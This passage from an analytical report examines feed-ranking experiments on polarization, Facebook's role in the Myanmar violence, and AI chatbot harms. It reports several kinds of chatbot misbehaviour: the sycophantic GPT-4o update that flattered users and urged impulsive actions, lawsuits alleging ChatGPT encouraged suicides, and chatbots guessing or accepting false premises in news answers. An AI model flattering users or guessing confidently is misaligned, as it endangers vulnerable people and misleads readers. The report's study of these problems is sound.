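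People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, but not measurably in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

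The two effects are similar in size, even though one group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts and the other only 23 per cent more. The intervals are so wide that the similarity could be chance.

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals about three years of the long-term change in American polarization. This comparison is useful for judging the size of the effects, but it doesn't show how long they last, because the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. If every week of a calmer feed added another 2.11 degrees, a year would add about 110, which is more than the thermometer's full range. The effect must level off or fade at some point, but the experiment was too short to show when.

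Demoting the flagged posts had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, which may be the most encouraging result for a company. A larger study might find a small drop in engagement.

### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Duration | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; users rated single tweets | Twitter, 2023 | One survey | Worse after ranked tweets |
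| Ranked to chronological | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change |
| Ranked to chronological | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Chronological to ranked | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Hostile posts moved down | X, 2024 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Hostile posts added | X, 2024 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |

The experiments that found effects on hostility were shorter than those that found none, so short duration probably doesn't explain the null results. People may react to a change at first and then get used to it.

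What the researchers changed seems more important. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more political content, while X's ranked feed contained more posts from activists but more entertainment too. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the part of the feed they suspected of causing hostility.

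The 2020 experiment may also have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was milder than usual. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that Meta used emergency "break the glass" measures around the 2020 election, which sharply reduced how much its ranking amplified posts.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. X's ranking changed opinions on current events but not affective polarization, perhaps because most people's feelings about the two parties are more settled than their views on a new criminal case.

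There is decent evidence that hostile posts make people a little more hostile for at least a few days, but little evidence that switching a whole ranking system on or off for individual users does the same.

### One person's feed and everyone's feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, but a regulator usually wants to know what would happen if the company changed everyone's feed.

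Let *Y*(own, others) be a person's hostility, which depends on that person's own feed and on everybody else's. Each feed is either ranked (R) or chronological (C). An experiment estimates

*Y*(C, R) − *Y*(R, R)

because nearly everyone else keeps a ranked feed, whichever group the person is in. Changing the whole platform has the effect

*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(R, R) = [*Y*(C, R) − *Y*(R, R)] + [*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, R)]

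The last bracket is the extra effect on a person with a chronological feed when everyone else switches to one too, and the experiments can't measure it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that average hostility is 60 when everyone has a ranked feed, 59 for a person who switches from it alone, and 52 when everyone switches. An experiment that switched only a few users would show a reduction of 1, although switching everyone would reduce hostility by 8.

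One reason to expect a large extra effect is that people write with the ranking in mind. Milli and colleagues point out that if angry posts reach more readers, users may learn to write more of them, and these posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Politicians and newspapers can learn to do the same. Someone who switches to a chronological feed while everyone else stays on the ranked one still reads posts written for the ranking.

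But the extra effect could also be small or work in the opposite direction. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, the people who write them might find wording that the language model misses, or take their readers to another app. The limits of the experiments make the population-wide effect uncertain, but don't show that it is large.

A better design compares whole communities, as the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges did for depression. For political violence, Amnesty International cites a study of a radio station that broadcast propaganda during the Rwandan genocide. Killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that received its signal than in those that did not. Comparing villages captures the effect of neighbours urging each other on, which an experiment on individual listeners would miss. However, the size of the effect doesn't apply to social media, because a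 radio station broadcasts the same thing to everyone.

### Facebook in Myanmar

People who argue that feeds can contribute to mass violence usually cite Myanmar. In August 2017, an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, attacked security posts and killed 12 people. The military responded by attacking hundreds of Rohingya villages. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative, and nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh within a year. Partly because troops had begun to build up weeks before the operation, the mission concluded that military leaders had planned it. It called for senior officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

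The UN mission on Myanmar told the Human Rights Council that for most users there, "Facebook is the Internet". It described the role of social media as "significant" and Facebook's response to hate speech as "slow and ineffective". In March 2018, its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its written report, the mission left open how far Facebook posts had led to actual violence and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

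A second UN body, the IIMM, later traced much of the hatred to Myanmar's military. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined what 43 Facebook pages had posted in the second half of 2017. Investigators found clear evidence that the military had secretly run the campaign through a network of pages that could reach millions of people, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). The International Court of Justice gave judgment in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar on 19 November 2026. Staschen (2026) counted 37 mentions of Facebook in the ruling, including in a passage on how the military used its network there to spread hatred. The case was between two states, so the Court did not rule on whether Meta was liable.

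Amnesty International reached the firmest conclusion about Meta, that the company had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty argues that Facebook's ranking promoted hateful posts because they attracted engagement, that the company's payments to publishers rewarded such posts, and that managers failed to act on repeated warnings from activists between 2012 and 2017. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. Victoire Rio, who then worked at a technology hub in the country, told Amnesty that she and her colleagues tested Facebook's reporting tool in 2017. Most reports took more than 48 hours to get a response, if they got one at all, and by then a post could have spread very widely.

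In 2014 Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post in reply to hateful content. An activist told Amnesty that the ranking software counted the stickers as engagement, so objecting to a post could make it more visible.

### What Facebook conceded and what remains unproven

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Facebook had been too slow to respond to abuse of its platform in Myanmar, according to a Toda Peace Institute policy brief. That November, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) presented the results of a review the company had commissioned. *Facebook Admits It Was Used to Incite Violence in Myanmar* (Stevenson, 2018) reported that the company conceded it had failed to prevent people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". *Human rights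 impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) argued that the review was less of an admission than the news coverage suggested.

Facebook conceded only that it had done too little to stop other people from misusing its service, whereas Amnesty says the company's own ranking spread the hatred. In 2022 Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to prevent this, and Meta declined to answer because of continuing lawsuits.

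The evidence about ranking is also weaker than the evidence about moderation. Most of the internal documents Amnesty relies on date from after 2017, and many describe Facebook worldwide. The most direct one about Myanmar, from November 2020, attributes 70 per cent of the views of a video by the nationalist monk Wirathu to software that automatically queued it after other videos. The ranking may well have worked similarly in 2017, but a document written three years later can't establish that.

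No one knows how many people would have died without Facebook, either. The military already had the soldiers and the plan. According to the UN mission, campaigners had used publications, speeches and rallies to spread hatred of the Rohingya before an earlier wave of violence in 2012, which killed at least 192 people. Some violence would therefore probably have happened without Facebook, though the killing in 2017 was on a far larger scale. Rio wrote in 2020 that it was difficult to tie the violence to individual posts, but that years of campaigning on Facebook had helped create overwhelming public support for the military's use of force.

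Two women who say that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages have asked a federal appeals court to rehear their case. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposes the request. The dispute is about Section 230, the same law that shaped the trial over K.G.M.'s depression, so American courts may never decide what caused the violence.

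Facebook hired more Burmese-speaking reviewers after 2018 and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese, but the problem persists. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) counted 612 posts with actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over one year. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) warns that hate speech is surging in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, while social media companies have cut back on moderation.

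### How to count a contributing cause

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. That test is hard to apply to the violence in Myanmar, where the army, extremist monks, decades of official discrimination and a social network all played some part.

Amnesty used a looser test from the OECD's guidance for multinational companies. Under this test, a company contributes to a harm if its activities cause the harm in combination with others' activities, or if they cause, facilitate or incentivise someone else to cause it. The contribution must be more than minor or trivial. John Ruggie, who wrote the UN's principles on business and human rights, added that it matters whether the company knew or should have known about the harm and how well it tried to prevent it. These are sensible questions about responsibility, but answering them doesn't measure how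 much harm the company added.

A risk analyst needs such an estimate, and can make one without proving that the platform was decisive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hate campaign has a 20 per cent chance of ending in mass killing without the platform and a 30 per cent chance with it, and that 10,000 people die if it does. The platform then adds

(0.30 − 0.20) × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.

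If the killing happens, the chance that the platform made the difference is

(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3,

assuming that the platform never prevents a killing that would otherwise have occurred. A court that asks whether the platform was more likely than not the deciding cause would find for the company. An analyst who grades the risk beforehand would still count 1,000 deaths. The platform might also make a massacre larger without making it more likely, which would require a separate estimate.

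### Why a search for failures misses it

A failure mode and effects analysis would probably have found some of the problems in Myanmar, such as a moderator wrongly approving a post or a report going unread for two days. But the analyst would normally rate each failure by the harm one post could do, and almost no single post would look capable of contributing to a massacre.

The same analyst would have had less reason to examine the ranking, because it was working. If Amnesty is right, the ranking correctly predicted that hateful posts would attract engagement and showed them to more people. The stickers also worked, and became a problem only in combination with the ranking. STPA is better suited to interactions like this, provided that someone names mass violence as a loss at the start.

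Measuring harm per user would also have missed the danger to Rohingya villagers. The danger came from soldiers and neighbours who used Facebook, and it made little difference whether the villagers had accounts themselves. A company could have surveyed every user in the country about their sleep, mood and satisfaction without learning that other people were in danger.

The military risk matrix would have worked quite well if somebody had entered the hazard in it. The standard covers only unintentional harm, and although the killers acted deliberately, the company did not intend the deaths. If the unit of assessment is one country for one year, even an added 1 in 500 chance of a Catastrophic outcome counts as Occasional and gets a High rating. To rate the hazard any lower, an analyst would have had to believe that the added chance was below 1 in 1,000. That would have been difficult to defend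 after July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Facebook therefore had grounds for a High rating three years before the attacks on the Rohingya villages.

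## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and users in crisis

Activists in Myanmar could see the Facebook posts they were reporting, but a chatbot writes its replies to one person, usually in private, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a harmful pattern. One of the best-documented cases comes from OpenAI itself. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

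### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

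A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.70 and a flattering one at 0.60, while users' ratings score them at 0.50 and 0.80. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.60(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w* > 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.50*w*

which is true once *w* exceeds 0.25. At a weight of 0.20 the model still learns to be frank, and at 0.30 it learns to flatter.

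The updated model did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

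The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

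Later experiments suggest that the favourable A/B test result was not due to chance. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

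People's initial preference for friendlier chatbots also fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults chatbots that varied in how much they behaved like a friend. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that tests a friendly model for only a few days will overestimate how much people will like it later.

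OpenAI's process left ChatGPT's personality to ordinary quality control, much as the car standard does with a hazard rated QM. The company has since promised to count problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

### When every reply looks acceptable

The fault that OpenAI's tests missed appeared in ordinary replies, but other faults appear only after a long exchange. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Checking that later answer would catch the failure, but testing only short exchanges would miss it.

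In other cases no reply breaks a rule when read alone. A man might tell ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask when her office closes. The answer looks harmless without the context of Monday's chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such risks, where the warning signs are spread over several messages or chats.

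The danger can also come from many replies pushing a user in the same direction. In their paper on social media and AI, Li and colleagues imagine a chatbot user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the user finds it increasingly hard to consider any other explanation.

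As an invented example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that her friends are against her, and each agreeable reply from the chatbot multiplies those odds by 1.1. No single reply moves her belief by more than about 2.4 percentage points. After 30 replies she is 81 per cent sure, yet a reviewer who read any one of them would probably approve it. The calculation assumes that nothing pulls her back, whereas in life a friend might call or the chatbot might give a better answer.

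### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The shares below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and The Decoder converted them to numbers of people based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
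| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together to get a total. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, the counts in the first two rows would rise to at least 630,000 and 1.35 million.

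These estimates are rough because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.10 per cent of users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15 per cent of users, nearly half of them wrongly.

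Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not measure the harm ChatGPT caused. Many people who call a crisis line are suicidal, but that does not mean the line made them suicidal. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know what ChatGPT replied, what the person did next, and what that person would have done without it. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced by 65 per cent the rate of responses that fell short of its rules on suicide and self-harm, but its announcement left out the starting rate, so it does not show how many poor replies remained.

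The 0.15 per cent figure is the share of users who may be in danger, not the share whom ChatGPT harms, so it is closer to the exposure grade in the car standard. It would be a mistake to enter it in the probability row of the military risk matrix, where it would count as Occasional and, with a Catastrophic outcome, give a rating of High.

The exposure is still large enough for a small effect to matter. If ChatGPT's replies raised the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of those 1.2 million people, 12 more people would die each week. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that increase, but also with an equal decrease, which would mean 12 fewer deaths each week.

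### Trials of chatbot use

Randomised trials can separate a chatbot's effects from problems its users already had, but the results depend heavily on what researchers compare the chatbot with.

Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot whose friendliness they varied in measured steps by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to emotional health by the end of the month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). They did increase attachment, and people felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. Attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, not far above the level of the typical model released in 2025.

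The team also looked for people who came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they interpret as a sign of dependency. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters rather than politics. It would be misleading to apply the 1 in 23 figure to 900 million users and get 39 million people, because the pattern isn't a diagnosis and most people aren't choosing between a friendly chatbot and a deliberately cold one. Still, it is a good example of an effect that is too mild for a severity table but common enough to matter.

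Talking with the chatbot about personal problems left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. This second comparison was not randomised, so it is less reliable.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who talked to a neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with others, and their general mood was no different. The researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so the effect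 of everyday use may be smaller. The main effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so this looks more like the small population-wide shifts Geoffrey Rose described than a problem for a vulnerable few.

Other trials found little effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The revised version reports no significant effects of these assignments. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall social effect in 183 people over 21 days. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard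 deviations or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as Ibrahim's.

In a trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person. The review also cites evidence in chatbots' favour, including experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being.

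A regulator would probably most want to know how ordinary AI use compares with no use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested this with 625 people. Those who gave up AI felt less lonely and socialised more. Their satisfaction with social contact also appeared to rise, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Some of the extra contact may have come from participants asking colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. This result doesn't contradict Ibrahim's finding on time spent with others, because comparing two chatbots, like comparing Instagram with other apps, can't reveal a harm they share.

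Longer studies also link chatbot use to worse outcomes, but they aren't randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, twice, about a year apart. Using it for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction can't fully make up for the missing answers. 404 Media reports that another study, which followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months, linked heavier chatbot use to loneliness.

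There is reasonable evidence that chatbots slightly reduce some people's contact with others or their enjoyment of it, but only weak evidence that they worsen mood in general.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Trials with a few thousand ordinary adults are far too small to detect very rare deaths, even if those deaths would add up across hundreds of millions of users. The public knows about such deaths mostly from lawsuits.

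In August 2025 Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in his suicide. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* covered the lawsuit and the company's admission that its safety controls degrade in long conversations. By February 2026 a court had combined a number of mental health cases into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

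In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

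These are allegations. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant facts.

If the parents in the epilepsy case are right, the schedule itself was dangerous, and a doctor who checked it could have said so. The harm in the suicide cases would be harder to catch by checking a single output, because it may depend on months of conversation. Families who sue over a chatbot have an advantage over families who sue over a feed, since a transcript can record exactly what the software wrote, but it can't prove what the person would have done without the chatbot.

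### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the wider problem of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons for it. First, a gradual change in a person leaves nothing obvious to copy and inspect. Second, cause and effect are hard to separate, since someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because of the isolation. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, against what baseline and for how long.

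They mainly dispute the inference that a chatbot is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable. They also suspect that chatbots adapt to their users more closely than feeds do. A feed mostly selects existing posts, while a chatbot can write a reply to the objection a user has just raised and, if it has memory, use something the user told it weeks ago.

Li and colleagues call the tighter feedback a hypothesis. They don't rank slow harms above catastrophes or assume that repeated use is harmful, since talking with a chatbot many times can also help a person learn or cope. They also warn that monitoring long histories means keeping very private conversations, so a badly designed safeguard could create a new harm.

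The GPT-4o episode supports part of their argument. OpenAI had no launch test for a behaviour that caused harm through repetition. But the company noticed the problem within three days, probably because the change was abrupt and affected everyone at once. If the model had become slightly more agreeable with each of several updates, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

One objection is that studying people for months would delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should match the product's role, so a personal adviser would need more testing than a tool for a single task. The delay need not be long. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a four-week trial before each would have been inconvenient but feasible.

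### Tests that follow a conversation

OpenAI has begun to test longer conversations, and in October 2025 it reported that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable on a set of difficult ones. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In automated grading, the new version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 97 per cent of hard cases on that subject, up from 50 per cent. Those rules are partly a matter of judgement. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

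In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates. An improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which would leave 40 per cent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave 10 per cent unsafe.

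Safety summaries cover only acute dangers, so they would not help a woman who slowly becomes convinced that her friends are against her. Tests with simulated users could show whether a chatbot keeps agreeing with her, but not whether a real person would end up lonelier. The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim studied real people over 20 and 12 conversations, respectively, but used older or smaller models. Ibrahim's team ran its experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

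## AI answers about the news and the state of shared knowledge

A wrong answer about who runs a country leaves the reader with a false belief but rarely injures anyone. False beliefs are an epistemic harm, and engineers' severity tables have no column for that. An analyst could add one, but deciding what it should measure is harder, because some of the damage is to what a whole population knows rather than to any one reader.

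### How journalists graded 2,709 answers

One of the largest studies of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether opinion was distinct from fact, and whether the answer added opinions that its source didn't contain. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

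Of the four assistants' answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31 per cent, and it explains why Gemini did so much worse (76 per cent) than the other three (30 to 37 per cent). The 45 per cent figure overstates how often readers were misinformed, because an answer with a missing or irrelevant link can still be true. The 20 per cent of answers with significant accuracy problems is a closer guide, and the four assistants had similar rates of these problems.

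Accuracy problems differ a lot in their consequences. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. Few people would be harmed by that mistake. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it, and a couple might change their plans because of that answer.

The journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and they didn't grade any human-written answers for comparison. They also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do.

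In the BBC's share of the data, 37 per cent of answers had a significant issue, down from 51 per cent in an earlier round. That drop is too large to be chance, though the product versions also changed. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could easily be chance with only a few hundred answers in each round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results in its coverage of an EBU event.

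### Newer tests and the problem of guessing

In May 2026, a company called Forum AI tested four newer models for *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The models answered 3,135 prompts, mostly about politics, and could search the web. An AI judge, which the team had calibrated against human experts, then checked each factual claim.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims that were false | Answers with at least one false claim |
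|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

The error rate here also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. About one in 23 of Claude's claims was false, but four in ten of its answers contained at least one false claim. Grok had a lower share of false claims than Claude but a slightly higher share of answers containing at least one, probably in part because each answer contained more claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the four models' answers about elections contained a factual error.

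These rates are uncertain. The human experts' agreement about which claims were false was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly differed over how strict to be, for example about whether a source supported the words "most states". The AI judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that came first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Some of ChatGPT's lead may come from such overrating.

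Many errors happen because a chatbot answers when it should decline for lack of reliable information. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of news questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share of answers that repeated false claims rose from 18 to 35 per cent. In the EBU study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

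OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU cites, blame training and tests that reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can't lower the score. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

*k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 3, a model would have to be at least 75 per cent sure.

Questions with a false premise test this habit well, because the honest reply is that the question is mistaken. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered one detail in real news stories from February 2026 and asked chatbots about the altered version. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20 per cent. The test used only 100 questions per model, all in English.

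The chatbots did far better on accurate questions. Six chatbots averaged 88 per cent across 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, and the best scored 95.6 per cent. In a separate check, scores were about 16 percentage points lower when the chatbots answered without a list of options.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

All these studies rate answers one at a time. That works when errors are unrelated, but people who use the same assistant may receive the same error.

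Suppose five friends each look up whether a new law bans something, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If they use unrelated sources and go with the majority, the group is wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, the group is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each friend's error rate is the same in both cases, but the second group is almost 12 times as likely to be wrong.

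Using different assistants helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still closer agreement. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model (90.5 per cent). If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

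Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies they tested made similar mistakes on news questions in Hindi, often because they relied on English sources. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent. A reader who compared two chatbots might have found that both made the same mistake.

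However, random choice is a low bar for comparison, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers, and neither study of shared errors reports how often people make the same mistakes. Newspapers also share errors when they print the same news agency's story. A shared error can also be easier to fix, since a company that corrects its assistant corrects it for everyone. The pope error would be easy to notice and fix, but a slightly wrong figure from an English source could last for years.

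### Better essays and fewer ideas

AI assistance can also make people's work more alike, even when nothing in it is false. Researchers usually measure this by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how close the embeddings are to one another.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative than unassisted ones, but the AI-assisted stories were significantly more similar to each other. It also reports three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. One of their comparisons used 2,200 college admissions essays, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). Their result is less relevant to everyday use because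 it compares people's essays with essays GPT-4 wrote alone, and most people combine their own writing with AI's.

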